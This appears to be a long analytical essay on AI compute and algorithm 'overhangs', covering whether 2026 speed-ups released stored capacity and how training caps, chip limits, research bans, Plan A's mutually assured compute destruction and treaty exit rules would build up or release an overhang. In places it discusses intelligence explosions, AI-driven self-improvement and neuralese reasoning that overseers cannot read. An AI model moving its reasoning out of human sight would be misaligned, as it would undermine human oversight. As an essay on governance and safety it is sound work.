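Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points in less than a year while loss stayed almost the same. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored lower than two of the others. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet similarly scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, progress sped up on three of four measures of capability at about the time reasoning models appeared. So developers who had stalled with one approach made faster progress with another, much as Astral Codex Ten's essay on new paradigms would predict.

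The best argument that the speed-up released an overhang comes from the LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. METR's line bends at almost exactly that time. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research, and then used the spare compute in a few successively larger runs. The next big improvement came five or six months after Spud, which fits gw's account, since outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months each.

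If gw is right, the 2026 episode meets most of the conditions Heninger was looking for. Progress on pretraining paused, chips and ideas kept accumulating, and rapid growth followed. The pause was natural, so the episode is more relevant to plateaus than to pauses imposed by treaty. It also gives a rough estimate of how quickly a laboratory can use up its accumulated chips and ideas, in this case months. That is faster than the decade after AlexNet but much slower than the one-day takeoffs in some of the calculations above. Outsiders could follow the growth model by model.

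OpenAI's explanation partly matches gw's. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and compute, and a smaller part to AI doing some of the work, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. But gw inferred this explanation from public remarks, and presents it as the one that others should have to disprove. The acceleration may not even be real. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, which the commentary calls possible but unlikely.

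Anthropic's speed-up seems to have had a different cause. After studying the company's internal data for 11 weeks, METR estimated that its progress had doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasoned that more computing power did not explain the change, and that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted so long. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version of METR's findings, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on that figure.

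An acceleration that came from a stock of unused ideas and chips should fade within a year or so as the stock runs out, while one that comes from AI doing research should continue and perhaps grow. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* observes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step up followed by the old rate of progress, but that this pattern no longer fits once its unreleased models are included. OpenAI also has an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, which METR left out of its fit. This evidence favors a lasting change, but it covers only a few months, and both causes could be contributing.

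Some of the compute overhang may remain. IT之家 reports that Kaplan said most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second and rents for $3 an hour, a run of that size costs about $200 million, or roughly 2% of what Anthropic recently spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. Most of that spending goes to serving customers and running experiments, but a company with that budget could afford a much larger training run if it thought one was worthwhile.

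OpenAI also deliberately paused some work in 2026. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release while it secured its research systems, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The mathematical results came soon afterwards, but this pause can't have caused the speed-up, because loss had been falling quickly since February and two weeks is too short to build up much of an overhang.

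### How far the analogies reach

A reader replying to Heninger's post at AI Impacts thought most technologies were poor guides to AI because their progress is limited by the difficulty of research on the technology itself, so nothing useful accumulates while that research stops. AI progress might instead be limited by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. AlexNet fits this argument well, because gamers paid for the chips during the years when neural networks were out of fashion.

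The example of record-breaking cars fits AI today less well. Their makers bought almost none of the world's jet engines, so their absence made no difference to engine design. AI companies are now the largest customers for advanced chips, and Heninger notes that they are the only customers for some, such as Google's own AI processors. A halt that drove them out of the market would slow the improvement in chips that the overhang argument expects to continue during the halt.

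The closest analogy therefore depends on the type of pause. Under a cap on only the largest training runs, users of existing models would keep paying for chips, as airlines paid for jet engines. If a treaty shut down most of the industry, AI would look more like nuclear power, whose suppliers and skilled workforce shrank as orders fell. In either case, a developer could use the chips already installed as soon as the restriction ended, whereas the drivers of 1945 had no jet engines in storage.

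No past technology could do its own research. As a participant in another discussion of overhangs remarked, faster airplanes did not design their successors. The rate of jumps in bridges, ships and explosives is therefore some evidence of how often human engineers make sudden leaps, but hardly any evidence about a software-driven intelligence explosion. Pachocki thinks that what happened in mathematics could happen in AI research. People in the field have often missed simple ideas for years, and he can imagine AI finding a large number of them as soon as 2027. Such a burst of discoveries would follow a period of acceleration, which is more common in Heninger's data than a jump after a pause.

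## Whether a slowdown can be designed to leave little overhang

Governments can slow AI by restricting training, chips or research. The size of the overhang depends on which they restrict, and its danger depends largely on how the restriction ends.

### What each restriction lets pile up

A cap on the size of training runs can leave the largest overhang, but the amount depends heavily on where governments set the cap. Suppose chips and algorithms keep improving at today's rates for three years, giving a 36-fold gain in compute and a 43-fold gain in algorithms. If the cap equals the size of today's largest runs, developers can apply each better algorithm to a run of that size, and only the extra compute goes unused. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that such a cap would not pause AI development. If the cap is a hundred times lower, a new model trained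 at the cap will still be weaker after three years than the best existing one (43 ÷ 100), so the frontier does not advance. Lifting a cap that low could release the whole 1,500-fold gain (36 × 43).

A limit on chips and factories leaves much less overhang. Developers can use every better algorithm on the chips they already have, so little accumulates except money and unfilled orders. Lifting the limit would also have a gradual effect, because a new chip factory takes four to five years to build. But software can still improve under such a limit, and if AI systems can set off a software-driven intelligence explosion on existing chips, a limit on new ones will not prevent it.

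A limit on algorithm research lets chips accumulate, though less obviously, because developers might keep them all busy serving customers or training larger models with old methods. Anyone who resumed research would then have far more chips for it than before. If researchers could publish new methods but not use them, those methods would accumulate too.

Governments could instead regulate how a company divides its compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, gives the example of a rule that reserves 80% of compute for customers and leaves 20% for research and development (80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded July 2026). However long the rule lasted, repealing it could multiply a company's research compute by five at most. But the company's total stock of chips would have grown in the meantime, so its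 AI would reach each later level of capability with more hardware than it would have without the rule.

Requiring that a share of compute go to safety work leaves almost no overhang if that share comes out of the compute for customers, because capabilities research carries on as before. Gan simulates this for a leading country whose rival is racing. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 57%. A 12-month pause that moves the research compute into safety lowers it to 29%, but the rival has caught up by the end. Both results assume that the danger ends when one country completes its takeoff. If the rival's AI remains dangerous after that, the chance of catastrophe is 99% with the safety share and 94% with the pause, so neither helps much unless the rival also holds back.

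A short delay by one company, such as Anthropic's six weeks, stores up a few weeks of ideas and little else.

| Restriction | What piles up | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs | Chips, and algorithms too if the cap is low | Largest sudden jump when it ends |
| Limit on chips and factories | Very little | AI may still speed up its own software |
| Limit on algorithm research | Chips, and any methods that researchers publish but may not use | Many chips ready for anyone who resumes research |
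| Limits on training, research and the use of chips together | Chips | Intrusive inspection |
| Required share of compute for safety | Almost nothing | Capabilities advance at nearly full speed |
| Short delay by one company | A few weeks of ideas | Very little time gained |

### Plan A: more hardware, slower software

Plan A is the most detailed attempt so far to decide which inputs should grow during a slowdown. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out the plan, the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

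From about 2030, the two governments would hold back software while hardware kept growing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes both governments observing the same ceiling on AI capability and raising it at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as good as the best human experts and, for about five years, use vast numbers of these systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe. If the problem remained unsolved in 2040, the pause could continue.

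The planners chose roughly ten years because they think going too slowly is also dangerous. Agreements between rivals lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The planners also assume that a country might hide about 1.5% of its chips, and calculate that a secret project with that many chips would need somewhat more than a decade to become a serious threat. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would let ever smaller groups train dangerous models.

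They prefer hardware because they think it is the safer way to make AI more capable. Developers can reach a given level with a large model and simple methods, or with a smaller model and more efficient ones. Today's models reason in text that people and other AI systems can read. A more efficient model might reason in internal numbers that nobody can follow, which researchers call neuralese. If governments banned neuralese, developers would need extra chips to make up for the lost efficiency. This extra requirement is known as a safety tax. Suppose readable reasoning takes ten times as much compute for the same result. Hardware growing 3.3-fold a year would make up the difference in about two years.

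Governments can also count and guard chips, but not ideas. Under Plan A, companies would publish their research so that outsiders could check it for dangerous practices. One of the plan's writers estimates that about 38% of all progress would then be available to secret projects. This assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data, two thirds of which would leak, and the other half from compute, a tenth of which would leak. If compute provided 80% of progress, the figure would fall to about 21%.

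The drawback of this choice is that the stock of chips, which Forethought called "dry tinder", keeps growing. It could make an intelligence explosion 25 times faster if the agreement broke down in 2033 and 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. Kokotajlo accepts that this is a serious problem. He told 80,000 Hours that a renewed race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute, and he made reversibility one of the plan's four principles.

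### The threat to destroy data centers

To make the growth reversible, each country would put its new data centers where the other could easily destroy them. The United States would build in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission from the other side to keep running. Each country would keep a protected reserve of chips about as large as its stock before the agreement, so if the agreement broke down, both would return to roughly where they started. The planners hope that each side would destroy its own data centers as it left, because it could not defend them, and that neither would need to bomb the other's.

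They call this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles an earlier proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who argued that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate AI and that this prospect would deter such attempts.

Even if the scheme worked perfectly, it would remove only the hardware overhang. People would still know every method published since 2030, so a new race would begin with roughly the old number of chips but better software.

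Forethought doubts that the scheme would work. Governments would have to notice a violation and respond within days, because a fast intelligence explosion might be over soon after. More than two countries might also be able to start one. If Europe caught up, for instance, the United States might have to rely on China to stop it.

Forethought worries most that a government able to respond would choose not to. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages attacks, but here it would discourage the response that the plan relies on, since a country that destroyed its rival's data centers would lose its own. If the United States broke the agreement, China could join the race with its data centers intact, or it could destroy the American ones and fall from about half of America's compute to about a tenth, because America's protected reserve is much larger. To prevent quick rebuilding, both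 countries would also have to destroy their new chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

As a remedy, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat easier to believe, but a false alarm could then ruin both economies.

The threat is also too drastic for ordinary disagreements. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no way to settle disputes short of complete destruction. It cites an episode in the scenario in which a Chinese company finds signs in 2031 that AI could learn on the job from small amounts of data, and other governments have to decide whether to let anyone pursue the idea. Such disputes would probably be common, and no government would destroy its economy over one.

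Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that anything like Plan A happens at 5 to 20%, and he thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it did. The co-author who warned that a badly run pause can be worse than none concedes that the same could be true of an otherwise well-managed slowdown if nobody dealt with the spare chips. Plan A therefore depends on an untried safeguard for those chips.

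### Forethought's alternative: software first

Forethought proposes that governments ban new data centers and chip factories, and then let AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement collapsed, a race would start with little more hardware than when the agreement began. The slowdown would also be more stable, because each government would be less tempted to break the agreement first.

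Forethought acknowledges two large drawbacks. Without extra chips to make up for the performance lost to safety measures, developers might have to choose between stopping and moving to neuralese, which is reasoning that humans can't read. Software also leaks more easily than hardware, so an algorithm that a supervised laboratory discovers could reach a secret project. Better security would help, and governments could favor methods that work only on very large clusters.

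On legibility, Forethought replies that researchers will have to learn to align neuralese systems eventually, because a permanent ban would leave a permanent overhang of forbidden methods. The choice is which AI systems help them learn. Plan A would use very capable models whose reasoning people could still read. Forethought's alternative would use weaker models but give researchers more time, because a collapse of the slowdown would be less dangerous.

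Forethought's best argument for starting with software is that a government could change its mind later. If neuralese proved too hard to align, the government could allow new data centers, although they would take a while to build. A government that had started with hardware and then found it could not rely on inspection or the threat of destruction would have to demolish very expensive data centers and factories. Forethought leans towards software first for this reason, but it isn't sure which approach is safer and suspects that the AI Futures Project isn't either.

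The argument seems right about buildings, but it overlooks that governments cannot take back a published algorithm, so a software-first approach also uses up an option.

Both plans also assume that officials can tell how fast software is improving. One critic of Plan A imagines an Indian company publishing a dataset that is supposed to make its chatbot smoother to use. Academics sense that the model has become smarter, but standard benchmarks show no change, and foreign regulators cannot establish what happened. Such an error would matter less under Plan A before a breakdown, because most progress would come from chips. Under Forethought's alternative, software would be the only source of progress, so officials would be trying to control the input they measure worst. If AI systems can improve algorithms rapidly on a fixed number of chips, software progress might be hard to keep slow.

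Some people would go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, along with many of the chips. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that secret projects would be a bigger problem. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage in a world full of chips, but might let it reach superintelligence first if almost everyone else had given theirs up.

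### Limiting training, chips and research together

MIRI's treaty proposal, by Scher and colleagues, restricts all the main inputs to AI progress at once, because progress would otherwise continue through any input left unrestricted. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and supervision, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

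The upper threshold is 10^24 FLOP, so frontier training would stop immediately. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times that threshold.

The treaty would control where chips are and how they are used, but it would not eliminate them. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to operate in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. Authorities would locate existing chips, track new ones, and check that large clusters were running existing models, not training new ones.

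The reason for the ban on research is the pace of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit at the same rate to stay equally confident that nobody could train a dangerous model outside a monitored facility. The limit would fall to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. A single discovery could also equal several years of ordinary progress. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' worth.

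Limits on research matter even more if Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm could reach superintelligence on one gaming graphics card. No cap on training runs would stop that, and Plan A's rule that companies publish their research might spread the idea to everyone. Scher and colleagues hope to stop such work before it succeeds, and they admit that their treaty would fail if someone developed such an algorithm.

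In the three-year calculation, a halt to research would remove the gain from algorithms and leave only the gain from compute, which is far smaller than the 1,500-fold total. But even slow growth in compute accumulates over a long halt. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every five years, it would be 64 times larger after thirty years.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the treaty could quickly turn its chips to training, leaving others little time to respond. If governments decommissioned the chips and the factories, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They keep the chips because running existing models is valuable and a stricter treaty would be harder to agree on. They are optimistic that strong inspection and the will to enforce the rules would be enough. That may be true for several years, but they want a halt that could last for decades,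 and decommissioning would suit that better.

A staged treaty would begin with transparency between governments and add restrictions as political support grew. Staging makes the treaty more achievable, but chips would keep accumulating until the stricter stages took effect.

### How growing compute strains an agreement

In Gan's model, growing stocks of chips strain an agreement even when both sides keep it, because they leave less time to respond to cheating. In the main example, after 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Changes to the agreement can change that date substantially.

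| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries gain from the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same amount of safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Restarting takes two months after someone discovers cheating | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |

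Shared safety research makes the pause safer, which gives both countries more to lose if the agreement ends and more reason to pay for monitoring.

Slower chip growth would help more directly, since in this model the time to respond shrinks only because compute grows. Gan gives a formula for how long an agreement between two equally strong countries lasts. If a secret program needs a 12-month lead to be decisive, the agreement lasts 12.4 months when compute doubles every six months, about 22 months when it doubles every year, and about two and a half years when it grows 1.6-fold a year. The AI Futures Project expects roughly that last rate in the later years of Plan A, but two and a half years is only half of the plan's five-year pause. If the number of chips stopped growing, the time to respond would stay the same, as Forethought's alternative would require.

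These dates are much less reliable than the direction in which they move. Gan invented the values that the two countries place on survival and on controlling AI, and the results are sensitive to them. With the 75% chance of catastrophe that Gan assumes for a full-speed takeoff, the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Under that assumption, the agreement would be worthwhile only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the agreement would hardly be worth signing, because the countries would gain less by avoiding a race.

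The model's standard of deterrence is also weak. At the start, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Governments that feared even one success would need far more monitoring, and the agreement would become too expensive sooner.

### Sudden expiry and gradual release

The overhang that builds up during a slowdown becomes dangerous mainly when developers can use it all at once. Finke therefore distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises a cap on training compute by one step, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement for good.

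Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when to end a slowdown. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specified when it would have achieved its purpose and should end. Most of their exit rules deal with a member who wants to leave early. Finke then graded seven kinds of condition for ending an AI agreement.

| Condition for easing the limits | Accuracy in tracking the risk | Ease of verification | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
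|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and society's readiness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body works out later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

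A fixed time limit is the easiest condition to agree on, but the worst for limiting an overhang. Developers who expected the agreement to lapse would spend its last years preparing. They could buy chips, hire staff and plan runs to start on the first day, so a known end date would make the surge larger. Every competitor would also begin at the same moment.

Finke recommends that an agreement run for five years while a new organization works out what would make it safe to continue. If the members could not then agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data center took to build. That should let the members stay ahead of an outsider that starts building.

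This proposal works well as long as the agreement holds, but badly if it fails. If the members let the agreement lapse after five years because they disagreed, and the supply of chips had kept growing at today's rate, nearly 400 times as much compute would become available at once. In Gan's model of a single developer, a takeoff after a five-year pause lasts about a month. A safer default would be to raise the cap by a small fixed step whenever the members failed to agree, so that nobody could cause a sudden release by refusing to compromise.

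Gradual release is slower than it sounds, because chips and algorithms keep improving while it happens. Let S be the overhang in orders of magnitude of effective compute, c the yearly rate at which the members raise the limit, and r the yearly rate at which the inputs grow. The overhang then lasts for

t = S / (c − r)

years. The 1,500-fold overhang from a three-year pause is about 3.2 orders of magnitude, and today's inputs grow by about 1.06 a year. If the members raised the limit at the pace of progress before the pause, c would equal r and the overhang would never shrink. Raising it one and a half times as fast would use up the overhang in six years, and raising it twice as fast would take three. Those years would bring faster progress than anyone experienced before the pause, just as AI approached its most dangerous levels.

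The members could avoid this by holding chips and algorithms fixed during the release. Progress at the old pace would then use up the overhang in three years. It would therefore be safer to ease the limit on training first and keep the limits on chips and research until the overhang was gone. Companies would push for the reverse, since they could profit from new chips and better algorithms long before they had permission to train a stronger model.

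Governments have no such choice with a natural plateau, which ends when somebody finds the missing idea. They can't schedule that discovery, and they can release the result in steps only if they already have rules in place. Of the restrictions discussed here, only a limit on the stock of chips would still help if the idea came as a surprise, but governments would have to adopt it while AI progress seemed to have stalled.
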